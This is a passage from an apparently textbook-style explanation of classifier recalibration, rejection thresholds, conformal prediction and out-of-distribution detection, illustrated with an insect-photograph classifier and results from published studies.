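Estimating P(y | x) directly is hard because no photograph appears twice. Recalibration instead estimates how often the classifier is right when its score is s, using a regression on one number, or on K numbers for the larger maps. This is easier because scores recur, at least approximately, so we can average the outcomes of different photographs with similar scores.

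The IID assumption makes the answer useful for new photographs. If the held-out and future examples are independent draws from the same distribution, so are their scores and outcomes, because the frozen classifier scores every photograph the same way. The share of right answers at a score of 0.95 is then the same for both, apart from sampling error. Log loss and squared error are both proper, so with enough data the map that minimizes either one is the true share P(right | s), even if the classifier is inaccurate.

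For binning, the sampling error has an explicit bound. Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, studied a version with B bins that hold equal numbers of the n held-out examples. With probability at least 1 − α over the draw of the held-out set, every value v that the recalibrated classifier can output satisfies

|P(right | g = v) − v| ≤ √( ln(2B/α) / (2(⌊n/B⌋ − 1)) )

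Each bin averages at least m = ⌊n/B⌋ − 1 outcomes, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of m independent outcomes differs from the true share by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2mε²). The probability that at least one of the B bins is off by that much is therefore at most 2B exp(−2mε²). Setting this limit equal to α and solving for ε gives the bound.

The same data determine both the edges of the bins and the shares inside them, but the inequality, which requires independence, still applies if the averages leave out the examples on the edges. Gupta and Ramdas show that, once the edges are known, the examples strictly between two edges still behave like independent draws from that range of scores.

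With 2,900 labels, ten bins and α = 0.1, all ten probabilities are within 0.1 of the true shares. An earlier analysis, in *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020), used separate held-out examples to set the bin edges and to estimate the shares. Gupta and Ramdas calculate that this approach needs about 17,500 labels for a weaker guarantee, which allows a 10% chance of a larger error on a random query. In their experiment on credit card defaults, binning without the split met this weaker standard with 500 labels.

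The formula doesn't depend on the size of the photograph or the number of weights in the network, so a small held-out set can correct a very large model. But 0.1 is a crude tolerance for a system whose threshold is 0.9, and reducing it to 0.02 with the same formula would take about 66,000 labels. Typical errors are much smaller than the bound, because the bound has to hold for every possible distribution and all bins at once. With 290 labels in a bin and a true share of 0.9, the standard error is about 0.018.

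Smooth maps have no comparable guarantee. Gupta and Ramdas cite an earlier theorem that only methods with a discrete set of outputs can have one without assumptions about the distribution. But Berta and colleagues found that smooth maps beat binning in practice, and that binning often made the Brier score worse even when it improved ECE. Kumar and colleagues combined the two by fitting a smooth map and then binning its outputs. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the number of labels needed for an error of ε with B bins grows as B + 1/ε², instead of B/ε² for binning alone. For 100 bins and an error of 0.1, that is 200 instead of 10,000. However, the result is only about as good as the best smooth map in the chosen family.

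### Which learners err in which direction

In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana compared the probabilities from ten learning algorithms before and after recalibration. According to Dietterich's summary, both the errors in the probabilities and the best recalibration map depended on the type of learner.

Support vector machines and boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, gave probabilities too close to 0.5. Their reliability diagrams were S-shaped, so Platt scaling suited them well. Naive Bayes gave probabilities too close to 0 or 1, because it multiplies the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent. If two measurements duplicate each other and each gives odds of 3 to 1, naive Bayes computes odds of 9 to 1, which turns a probability of 0.75 into 0.90. Platt scaling fitted this distortion poorly, and isotonic regression did better.

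Random forests, which average the votes of many decision trees, were fairly well calibrated except near 0 and 1. Scikit-learn gives the 2005 paper's explanation that a forest can output 0 only if every tree does, and noise in the trees can only move the average up from 0. The neural networks of the time were usually well calibrated on two-class problems.

Dietterich estimates from the 2005 results that Platt scaling needs about 500 held-out labels and isotonic regression needs between 4,000 and 8,000. The scikit-learn documentation gives a lower figure from the same paper, with isotonic regression doing at least as well as Platt scaling above about 1,000 labels. The two figures need not conflict, since isotonic regression could overtake Platt scaling well before it stops improving.

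*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (2026), a later study of tabular data, supports the view that the shape of the error matters. It tested recalibration on a standard data set about customers leaving a telephone company. Isotonic regression was best for four of five classifiers. Temperature scaling failed on tree-based classifiers that gave extra weight to the rarer class in training, which pushed their probabilities into two peaks. A likely reason is that such weighting shifts all the log-odds towards the rarer class. For example, a weight of 3 turns a true probability of 0.25 into 0.5, which no temperature can change in a two-class problem. Platt scaling can correct such a shift with its parameter b, and it worked well on the worst-calibrated classifiers.

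That was a single data set. Across 104 two-class data sets and eight common types of model, Berta and colleagues found that no recalibration map consistently did better than leaving the probabilities unchanged.

### Deep networks since 2017

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of 2017 were no longer well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, the average confidence of LeNet, a small network designed in the 1990s, closely matched its accuracy. ResNet-110, which has 110 layers, was more accurate but much too confident. The table gives some of their ECE results as percentages. On this scale, the insect classifier's ECE of 0.06 would be 6%.

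| Network and data | Uncorrected | Temperature | Binning | Isotonic | Matrix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110, CIFAR-100 | 16.53 | 1.26 | 2.66 | 4.99 | 25.49 |
| ResNet-50, 200 bird species | 9.19 | 1.85 | 4.34 | 5.22 | 21.13 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 5.48 | 1.86 | 4.36 | 4.77 | did not converge |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-100 | 4.85 | 2.02 | 6.48 | 2.35 | 13.24 |
| Text network, Reuters news | 0.85 | 0.91 | 1.75 | 1.15 | 1.58 |

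Temperature scaling, which fits a single parameter, reduced ResNet-110's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%. Matrix scaling made the same network's calibration worse because it had to fit 10,100 parameters to 5,000 held-out images. Vector scaling fits a separate multiplier for each class, but the fitted multipliers were nearly equal. Guo and colleagues concluded that the networks' miscalibration was mostly uniform overconfidence across classes. The Reuters network was already well calibrated, and temperature scaling made its calibration slightly worse.

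Guo and colleagues explain this by the training loss. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still lower its log loss on them by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error on test images fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on them got worse. Greater depth, greater width and weaker regularisation were all associated with higher ECE, although Guo and colleagues did not claim to have shown the cause.

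Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, measured the calibration of 180 image models from 16 families and found that the trend had not continued. Some of the most accurate models were also among the best calibrated, notably Vision Transformers and MLP-Mixer, which process an image as a sequence of patches and do not use the convolutions of older networks. They kept their advantage after temperature scaling. Within most families, larger models were still slightly worse calibrated. The amount of pretraining data made little difference. One model had an ECE of about 1.8% after temperature scaling whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

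More recent networks are often underconfident instead. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found this for ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA on ordinary ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for an older Vision Transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 1.6% for ConvNeXt and 2.1% for the Vision Transformer, so the more accurate network also became the better calibrated one.

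The best map also depended on the data. On ImageNet, isotonic regression and a smooth curve called a spline beat temperature scaling. On four sets of medical images, temperature scaling and a close variant were the most reliable, although they helped less with breast ultrasound, retinal scans and chest X-rays than with photographs of skin. Small held-out sets may partly explain the smaller improvement, since the breast data contained only 780 images in total. A developer therefore cannot infer the direction of the error, or the best correction, from a network's age or accuracy alone.

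### What recalibration cannot do

Temperature scaling never changes the top answer, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number preserves their order. A network that mistakes a mayfly for a stonefly will still do so afterwards, though perhaps with less confidence. Vector scaling, matrix scaling and separate maps for each class can change the top answer, which is not always an advantage. Guo and colleagues found that binning each class separately tended to reduce accuracy.

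A recalibration map that always rises with confidence does not change how the answers are ranked, so the original and corrected insect classifiers both have an AUROC of 0.65. A threshold of 0.85 on the corrected confidence accepts the same 500 photographs as a threshold of 0.90 on the original. Recalibration helps the developer choose the right threshold for given losses, but it does not improve the selection of photographs at the same coverage. Isotonic regression can change AUROC slightly by creating ties, but it never reverses the order of two photographs.

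With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by confidence, because the top probability depends on all the logits. For example, logits of 10, 9 and 0 give a confidence of 0.73, and logits of 1.8, 0 and 0 give 0.75. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.62 and 0.55, so the first input now ranks higher. Such changes can improve or worsen the ranking, and the temperature is not chosen for its effect on the ranking.

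Berta and colleagues point out that no function of the classifier's output can reduce its refinement error, because inputs with the same output get the same correction. Suppose a real caddisfly larva gets the same confidence of 0.97 as the scrap of leaf, and the classifier is right about 90% of the held-out larvae at that score. Recalibration lowers both confidences to 0.90. That is correct on average for the larvae, but the leaf still passes any threshold below 0.90. More held-out larvae would make the 0.90 more precise but wouldn't change the result for the leaf. The IID assumption excludes objects like the leaf from the calculation. Even for known classes, Hekler and colleagues found that recalibration could do harm when the test images were heavily corrupted.

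## Rejection thresholds and prediction sets with guarantees

Recalibration gives the survey a more accurate confidence for each photograph, but someone still has to decide how much confidence is enough. They can weigh how bad an error would be against how bad a rejection would be, or they can choose an acceptable error rate and find a threshold that achieves it.

### Chow's rule

Chow's rule is to reject when the top probability is below 1 − c, where c is the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of a wrong answer. If a taxonomist's check costs $3 and a wrong entry in the survey costs $12, c is 0.25 and the threshold is 0.75.

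With two classes and c = 0.2, the system answers "class 1" if the probability of class 1 is above 0.8, "class 2" if it is below 0.2, and rejects in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the exact probability doesn't otherwise matter, since 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. The probabilities therefore need to be accurate only near the thresholds for this purpose.

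Chow assumed the true probabilities are known. According to *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010), Fumera and colleagues found that his rule performs poorly when the estimated probabilities are far off, and they proposed a separate threshold for each class. Separate thresholds would help a network like the ResNet-50 described earlier, whose accuracy at a given confidence depended strongly on the predicted class.

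### The risk-coverage curve

Costs are often hard to state. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) give the example of an autopilot that can hand control back to the driver, where the right cost for each handover is unclear. They prefer to let the user choose an error rate.

The risk-coverage curve shows the risk, or error rate on the answered inputs, at each level of coverage as the threshold moves. For the 1,000 held-out photographs, it has three points:

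| Lowest confidence accepted | Answered | Wrong | Coverage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1,000 | 225 | 100% | 22.5% |
| 0.80 | 800 | 145 | 80% | 18.1% |
| 0.95 | 500 | 70 | 50% | 14.0% |

A score that ranked every right answer above every wrong one would give zero risk up to a coverage of 77.5%. A score unrelated to correctness would give a risk of about 22.5% at any coverage. The insect classifier's score falls between the two, and rejecting half the photographs lowers the risk by only about a third.

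Chow's rule picks a point on this curve. Lowering coverage from 100% to 80% avoids 80 errors but adds 200 rejections, which is worthwhile if c is below 80/200, or 0.4. Lowering it from 80% to 50% avoids 75 errors and adds 300 rejections, so c must be below 0.25. Rejecting the last 500 photographs avoids 70 errors, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 0.14. These three limits are one minus the corrected confidences of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.86.

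If the probabilities are calibrated, the threshold is also a lower limit on accuracy for the accepted inputs. Dietterich notes that this accuracy will usually be higher than the threshold. For example, if the survey accepts photographs with a corrected confidence of at least 0.75, its accuracy on them is 82%, because most of them have a confidence of 0.86.

### Certifying a threshold

The risk of 14% is a measurement on 500 photographs, and the true risk could be higher. Suppose the developer fixed the threshold at 0.95 before looking at the held-out labels. Under the IID assumption, the accepted photographs are then independent draws from the distribution of all photographs that the system would accept. By Hoeffding's inequality, with probability at least 1 − δ,

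true risk ≤ measured risk + √( ln(1/δ) / (2m) )

where m is the number of accepted examples. For m = 500 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.055, so the developer can be 95% confident that the true risk is below about 19.5%.

Hoeffding's inequality is convenient but loose. The exact bound is tighter. It is the error rate at which 70 or fewer errors in 500 answers would have a 5% probability, which is about 16.8%. Geifman and El-Yaniv use this exact bound.

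Neither calculation is valid if the developer tries several thresholds on the held-out photographs and keeps the best one. Each bound has a 5% chance of failing, and picking the best result favours thresholds whose measured error was low by luck. The simplest correction is to divide δ, the failure probability, by the number of thresholds. The insect classifier has three, so δ becomes 0.05/3 for each bound. All three bounds then hold together with 95% confidence, and the Hoeffding limit at 50% coverage rises from 19.5% to 20.4%.

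If every photograph has a different confidence, there are as many possible thresholds as held-out examples. Geifman and El-Yaniv use a binary search to test fewer of them. Their algorithm sorts the examples by confidence and first tries the middle value as the threshold. If the bound on the risk is below the target, the algorithm lowers the threshold to accept more inputs. Otherwise it raises the threshold. The search takes ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, where m now counts all the held-out examples and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Each step gets an equal share of δ. With 1,000 examples there are ten steps, and the smaller share raises the exact limit for 70 errors in 500 from 16.8% to 18.4%.

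Their proof sketch treats the ten thresholds as fixed, but each one after the first depends on labels that the algorithm has already used. A strict proof would divide δ among all of the roughly 1,000 thresholds that the search could reach, and the limit would then be about 21%.

Geifman and El-Yaniv tested the method on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 and about 25,000 held-out photographs. They set a target error rate of at most 2% with 99.9% confidence, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among the network's top five. On separate test photographs, the system answered 59% and made errors on 1.9% of those. When only the top label counted, it answered 26% under the same target. These results were strong for 2017, even though the competence score was just the largest softmax probability, without recalibration. The method needs a score that ranks answers well, and it uses the held-out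 labels to estimate the error rate at each threshold.

They also tried a score that measures how much the prediction varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off. On ImageNet at 60% coverage, counting only the top label, this score had an error rate above 20%, compared with 10% for the softmax probability. In *SelectiveNet* (2019), the same researchers trained the classifier and the rejection rule together for a coverage chosen in advance, so the network did not have to fit the examples it would reject. Dietterich describes the improvement over the softmax probability on CIFAR-10 as slight.

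### Split conformal prediction

A system that is unsure between two genera can also give the taxonomist both names. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their colleagues developed from the late 1990s, outputs a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability 1 − α. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

1. Train the classifier, and choose a score s(x, y) that is high when label y fits input x badly. A simple choice is 1 − p̂(y | x).
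2. Compute the score of each of the n held-out examples, using its true label.
3. Sort these scores, and take the ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off q.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most q.

With 99 held-out photographs and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the 90th smallest score, because 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90. If that score is 0.80, the set contains every genus with a probability of at least 0.20. For a photograph whose genera have probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the set contains the first two.

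The proof needs only exchangeability. The new photograph and its true label, which is still unknown, have a score too, making 100 scores in total. If the scores are exchangeable and there are no ties, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. If its rank is 90 or lower, at most 89 held-out scores are below it, so the 90th smallest held-out score is above it and the set contains the true label. If its rank is 91 or higher, at least 90 held-out scores are below it, and the set misses the true label. The set therefore contains the true label with probability exactly 90/100, and ties can only increase this probability.

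This argument does not depend on the quality of the classifier. A poor classifier gives true labels low probabilities, so the cut-off is high and the sets are large. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) emphasise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* that any score gives valid coverage, but a badly chosen one can make the sets too large to be useful. With fewer than nine held-out examples, the system must output every label to guarantee 90% coverage.

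Full conformal prediction needs no held-out set. It adds the new photograph to the training data with each possible label in turn and retrains the classifier each time, which means 54 training runs per photograph for the insects.

Dietterich describes a more direct way to build a set from calibrated probabilities. The system adds labels, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities sum to at least 1 − α. If the target is 90% and the two most probable labels have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.31, those two are enough because they sum to 0.91. The method is only as reliable as the probabilities, although a small modification gives it a conformal guarantee.

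The 90% is an average over possible held-out sets as well as over new photographs. A developer has only one held-out set, and its cut-off may be too low or too high. For IID data without ties, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) gives the distribution of the true coverage:

coverage ~ Beta(k, n − k + 1)

where k is the rank of the cut-off, here 90. With 99 held-out photographs, the coverage is between about 85% and 94% for nine held-out sets in ten. With 1,000 photographs, it is between 88% and 92% about 96% of the time, according to *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024). *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) considers 1,000 examples sufficient for most purposes.

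### Reading a set as a competence signal

The size of the set indicates how far to trust the classifier. If the set has several labels, the classifier cannot distinguish between them at the chosen level, and if the set is empty, no label fits well. The natural rule is to answer when the set has exactly one label and reject otherwise.

However, a 90% guarantee for all sets does not mean that 90% of the single labels are right. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, derive the correct figure for two classes. A set with both labels is never wrong, and an empty set always is. All the remaining errors must therefore be in the sets with one label:

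error rate of single labels = (α − P(empty)) / P(single)

Suppose a system that separates stoneflies from mayflies has a 90% coverage target, and 60% of its prediction sets have one label, 38% have two and 2% are empty. The single labels then have an error rate of (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.60, or 13%, which is higher than the 10% a user might assume. With more than two classes, sets of several labels can also be wrong, so the formula gives an upper limit on the single-label error rate.

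Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues show that several earlier papers used incorrect error rates for single labels. Their formula is exact when the system learns the true label after each prediction. With a fixed held-out set, the formula needs an extra allowance for the variation in coverage described above. A user can estimate the error rate for any α without the true labels, by counting the empty and single-label sets in a large batch, and so choose a balance between error and rejection. The choice may be limited, as on a data set about whether chemicals biodegrade, where a simple nearest-neighbour method never gave a single label for more than about 40% of the inputs and rejected the rest.

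### Coverage on average and coverage for each input

If very young larvae make up 10% of the photographs, a system can reach 90% coverage while being wrong about all of them, as long as it is right about all the remaining specimens. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example, in which a doctor predicts how much a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure, using intervals with 95% coverage. The intervals could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right for more than 95% of older patients.

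Patients would prefer a guarantee for someone with exactly their age, history and symptoms. In the notation used here, the set C(x) would have to satisfy

P(y in C(x) | x) ≥ 1 − α

for every input x and for any distribution of the data. When inputs are so varied that no single one has a positive probability of recurring, this is impossible to achieve in a useful way. One trivial solution is to output all 54 genera 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that every method with the guarantee is just as uninformative.

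Their proof takes any photograph x and any label y, even a clearly wrong one. It compares our world with a second world that differs only in that, with a tiny probability ε, the camera produces exactly x and its label is y. In the second world, x always has the label y, so the method must include y in C(x) at least 90% of the time. But n examples from the second world will almost certainly not contain x, so the method has almost the same data in both worlds, and its chance of including y can differ by at most nε. Because ε can be as small as we like, the method must include y at least 90% of the time in our world too. The same is true of all 54 labels, so C(x) contains at least 0.9 × 54 = 48.6 labels on average.

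The theorem allows for cases where a single photograph has a completely different label from all those that resemble it. If we assume that similar inputs have similar label probabilities, a method can approach the right coverage for each input as the data grow. This assumption is often plausible, but the guarantee then depends on it, and a finite sample cannot confirm it.

A weaker requirement is 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. An easy way to meet it is to ask for 99.5% coverage overall. Errors then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one such group, they are at most 5% of it. However, the intervals become very wide. Barber and colleagues prove that no method can produce much narrower intervals, because the requirement covers every possible group of that size, including arbitrary collections of patients with nothing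 in common.

As with multicalibration, the groups have to be chosen in advance. Mondrian conformal prediction computes a separate cut-off for each group from that group's held-out examples. With 99 photographs of mature larvae and 99 of very young ones, each cut-off would be the 90th smallest score in its group, and each group would have at least 90% coverage. The rank argument still applies because the examples within a group are exchangeable. The groups can also be the true labels. The system then compares the score for each possible genus with held-out scores from that genus, so rare genera have the same coverage guarantee as common ones. A genus with fewer than nine held-out examples will be in every 90% set.

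Group guarantees don't address differences within groups, and using smaller groups requires more held-out data in total. Barber and colleagues also consider larger families of groups, such as all inputs within some distance of a given point, and show that more complex families require wider intervals. Other researchers add assumptions. For example, *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) cites a method by Zhang and Candès that gives approximate guarantees if the scores follow a mixture distribution.

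### What a conformal interval captures

Conformal prediction also works for predicting numbers, such as the length of a larva. In the simplest version, the score is the absolute error of the prediction, and the interval extends by the cut-off on either side of the prediction. Dietterich points out that all intervals then have the same width, so the system cannot use width to decide which predictions to reject. He prefers quantile regression, in which the system learns a lower and an upper limit that vary with the input. It then uses the held-out data to calculate how far to move both limits outwards or inwards to get the right coverage. The system can reject an input if its interval is too wide.

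According to Dietterich, such an interval captures uncertainty from sources such as missing features, noisy measurements, noisy labels, a model that is too simple and a bad learning algorithm. It also allows for imputed values, provided the data were missing at random. All of these cause errors on the held-out examples, and larger errors there make the intervals wider.

He lists three things the interval does not capture: too little training data, local epistemic uncertainty and distribution shift. A model with little training data will make larger errors on held-out examples too, but split conformal prediction measures only the errors of one trained model, not how different the predictions would have been with another training sample. The interval can miss local epistemic uncertainty because rare inputs have little influence on a cut-off computed from all the held-out data. A rare colour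 form might account for one held-out photograph in a thousand, and the interval for it could be far too narrow without noticeably affecting average coverage.

Distribution shift breaks the exchangeability that the proof assumes. The scrap of leaf that the classifier labels as a caddisfly species with a softmax confidence of 0.97 has a score of 0.03 for that species, far below a cut-off of 0.80, and every other species has a score of at least 0.97. The conformal set therefore contains one label, as it would for an easily recognised larva.

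## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Recalibration and conformal prediction learn only from held-out photographs of known insects, so neither gives grounds for rejecting the scrap of leaf. An anomaly detector gives each input x a score A(x) that measures how much x differs from the training data. The system rejects x if A(x) is above a threshold, however confident the classifier is.

### Rare, new, shifted or simply wrong

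A stonefly that lost two legs in the net looks odd, but every survey produces a few such specimens, so it is a rare example from the training distribution. A stonefly whose genus is not among the training labels belongs to a novel class. If the laboratory buys a new camera, all later photographs come from a shifted distribution, although the insects and their labels stay the same. The classifier will also sometimes make a classification error by mistaking an ordinary, well-photographed mayfly for one of a similar genus.

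Anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, such as a novel class or photographs from a new camera, while a competence model has to find the classifier's errors. These only partly overlap. The classifier may correctly label the damaged stonefly and most of the new camera's photographs, so rejecting them would waste the expert's time. The misidentified mayfly looks ordinary, so an anomaly detector would miss it. If 1,000 photographs include 30 from novel classes and 100 ordinary specimens that the classifier mislabels, a perfect detector of novel classes would stop only 30 of the 130 wrong answers.

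Researchers use several names for these problems. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses "semantic shift" for the arrival of new classes and "covariate shift" for a change that preserves the labels. It reserves "out-of-distribution detection" for deciding whether an input comes from a different distribution. An anomaly, as the paper uses the term, can also be a rare example from the original distribution, like the damaged stonefly.

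### Measuring distance

The simplest anomaly score is the distance from the query to the nearest training example:

A(x) = min_i d(x, x_i)

A single stray training example can make this score too low, so most versions average the distances to the k nearest examples. The local outlier factor also adjusts for regions where the training data are sparse. Roughly, it divides the query's average distance to its neighbours by the neighbours' average distance to their own neighbours. If the query is 2 units from its neighbours and they are 0.5 units from theirs, the score is 4. If the neighbours are also 2 units from theirs, the score is 1, which means the query is about as isolated as its neighbours.

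Isolation Forest computes no distances. It builds many random decision trees, each of which repeatedly picks a feature at random and cuts the data at a random value between the lowest and highest, until every training example is alone. Suppose all the larvae in a sample are 8 to 10 mm long except for one of 30 mm. A random cut on length falls between 10 and 30 mm with probability 20/22, so the first such cut will isolate the long larva 91% of the time. A typical larva needs many cuts. The score is

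A(x) = 2^(−h(x)/c(n))

where h(x) is the number of cuts needed to isolate x, averaged over the trees, and c(n) is the expected number for a random tree with n examples. An input that takes the expected number of cuts scores 0.5, and one that takes half as many scores 0.71.

The Mahalanobis distance takes account of how much each feature normally varies. For a neural network with features z, developers compute the mean μ_k of the features for each class k and a covariance matrix Σ that all classes share. The score is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

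A(x) = min_k (z − μ_k)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_k)

If two features are uncorrelated and have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 in the first adds 25 to the score, but the same deviation in the second adds 0.25.

Another approach is to give the system a second task at which it should fail on unfamiliar inputs. Dietterich describes a self-driving van, built by Dean Pomerleau in the early 1990s, whose network produced both a steering angle and a copy of the camera image. A poor copy was a sign that the steering was unreliable. Dietterich says very few people can get this to work with deep networks, because a powerful network may learn to copy any image.

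### Which detectors work on tables of measurements

Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, compared eight detectors on numerical data. They took 19 public data sets, on subjects from satellite images to wine, and divided the examples in each into normal and anomalous ones, usually by class. They then built 25,685 test sets from these examples, varying how common the anomalies were, how closely they resembled normal examples, how tightly they clustered and how many irrelevant features the data contained.

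On 41% of the test sets, no detector had an AUROC clearly better than chance, so Emmott and colleagues left these out of their averages. They averaged the log-odds of the AUROC, which the table converts back:

| Test sets | Best detector | Isolation Forest | Local outlier factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | Isolation Forest, 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| No irrelevant features added | Kernel density estimate, 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
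| Many irrelevant features added | Isolation Forest, 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Tightly clustered anomalies | Angle-based detector, 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

Isolation Forest performed best overall, mainly because irrelevant features harmed it less than they harmed the other methods. A kernel density estimate, which places a small bump of probability on each training example and adds the bumps up, did better than Isolation Forest when there were no irrelevant features. A method that compares the angles between a query's neighbours did best when the anomalies formed tight clusters.

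The choice of data affected the results more than the choice of detector. A statistical model that included the parent data set, the detector and the four varied properties explained 50% of the variation in the results. Leaving out the detector reduced this to 45%, while leaving out the parent data set reduced it to 26%. Emmott and colleagues could make either of two other detectors outperform Isolation Forest by picking four of the 19 parent data sets, so a new method's success on a handful of data sets is weak evidence that it is better in general.

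### Why distances falter on learned features

All these data sets came with features that people had chosen to measure. *The Familiarity Hypothesis* (Dietterich and Guyer, 2022) uses the classic iris flower data set to show why such features help. If the training data contain only the species versicolor and virginica, the third species, setosa, is an obvious outlier because its petals are much shorter. For photographs, developers usually apply the detector to the features z that a network has learned, and the results are much worse.

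Garrepalli (2022), in *Oracle Analysis of Representations for Deep Open Set Detection*, trained a network on 80 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and tested whether anomaly scores could separate images of these classes from images of the other 20. All the images came from the same collection, so the scores could not rely on differences in image quality. Isolation Forest, which had won the tabular benchmark, had an average AUROC of 0.51 over five random choices of classes, which is about chance. The local outlier factor averaged 0.44.

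One reason detectors can miss unfamiliar inputs is that a classifier needs to keep very little information about an image. Garrepalli points out that seven bits are enough to name one of 80 classes, and training rewards the network for discarding the rest. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks until it was 95% accurate, then showed it dogs. Nothing in its training required it to tell dogs from cats, and the features it computed for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. Detection using the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

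Even when the features contain the difference between novel inputs and the training data, most of them are irrelevant to it. Li and colleagues used the novel images to find the most useful directions in the feature spaces of four ImageNet networks. Limiting the Mahalanobis distance to those directions raised its AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set of novel images made detection worse on others, so a developer who doesn't know which novel inputs will appear can't choose the directions in advance.

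Novel images also tend to lie in the middle of a network's feature space. When Dietterich and Guyer plotted the features of a network trained on six classes, they found that training had pulled those classes outwards into separate clusters, while most images of four novel classes stayed in the middle. A detector that looks for points beyond the edge of the data will miss these images, which may be why the local outlier factor did worse than chance.

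Some researchers have had better results with classical methods. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (2021) reports that these methods detected foreign inputs better than the specialised techniques of the time on common benchmarks. Such benchmarks usually take their foreign images from a different data set, like the house numbers in the ALICE test. Those images may be easier to detect, which could explain much of the disagreement.

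### Using the classifier's own scores

In 2016 Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed a baseline that needs no separate detector. It treats an input as unlike the training data if the largest softmax probability, which is also the simplest competence score, is low. A similar method uses the largest logit instead. The softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so it loses information about the overall strength of the evidence that the largest logit keeps.

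In Garrepalli's test, the maximum logit had an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the softmax probability. To estimate how much a better score could improve on this, he trained a supervised classifier on the same features, using labelled examples of both known and novel classes. This "oracle", which no real system could have, reached 0.80, or 0.82 when the network had also been trained on all 100 classes. By this measure, a better anomaly score could have gained at most about 0.08 on the original features. There was more room for improvement on CIFAR-10, with six known and four novel classes, where the maximum logit reached 0.78 and the two oracles reached 0.91 and 0.99.

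Dietterich and Guyer compared the scores on more data sets, with these AUROCs:

| Data set (known / novel classes) | Maximum logit | Maximum softmax | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (6 / 4) | 0.883 | 0.878 | 0.597 |
| CIFAR-100 (10 / 10) | 0.757 | 0.726 | 0.540 |
| ImageNette (6 / 4) | 0.814 | 0.784 | 0.454 |
| ImageNet, easy (1,000 / 1,000) | 0.818 | 0.785 | 0.635 |
| ImageNet, hard (1,000 / 1,000) | 0.732 | 0.718 | 0.515 |

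Training a better classifier is the easiest way to improve these results. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that a network's ability to detect novel classes was closely correlated with its accuracy on the known ones, across architectures and training losses. They trained an ordinary classifier with up-to-date techniques, such as randomly altered images and a carefully varied learning rate, and used its maximum logit as the score. This matched or beat specialised methods on several benchmarks. The best existing method was only marginally ahead when they improved its classifier in the same way.

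Garrepalli suggests that the correlation arises because known images that the classifier gets wrong also tend to have low scores, which makes them hard to distinguish from novel images. A more accurate classifier gets fewer known images wrong. A competence model doesn't need to distinguish the two groups, because it should reject both. AUROC for novel classes counts a rejected misclassification as a false alarm, so it understates how useful the maximum logit is for deciding when to answer.

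Novel classes that resemble known ones remain hard to detect. The novel classes in the last row of the table are closer in meaning to the known ones than those in the row above. *From Coarse to Fine-Grained Open-Set Recognition* (Lang, 2024) uses the term "familiarity trap" for novel categories so similar to the training categories that the classifier accepts them with high confidence.

More recent methods and much larger networks have not solved this. *GHOST*, a method from 2025, fits a separate Gaussian distribution to the features of each class and uses it to rescale the logits, because detection can work well for one class and badly for another. In the same year, Li and colleagues tested networks up to DINOv2 ViT-G/14, a very large vision model pretrained on images from the internet. The task was to separate ImageNet photographs from ImageNet-OOD, which contains similar photographs of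 other classes. Even an oracle trained on labelled examples of both had an AUROC below 0.95, where 1 is perfect, and the best of six practical detectors did worse. When the score came from the logits, thresholds that accepted 95% of the ImageNet photographs also accepted more than 60% of foreign images, on average across 14 networks and several sets of such images.

### The familiarity hypothesis

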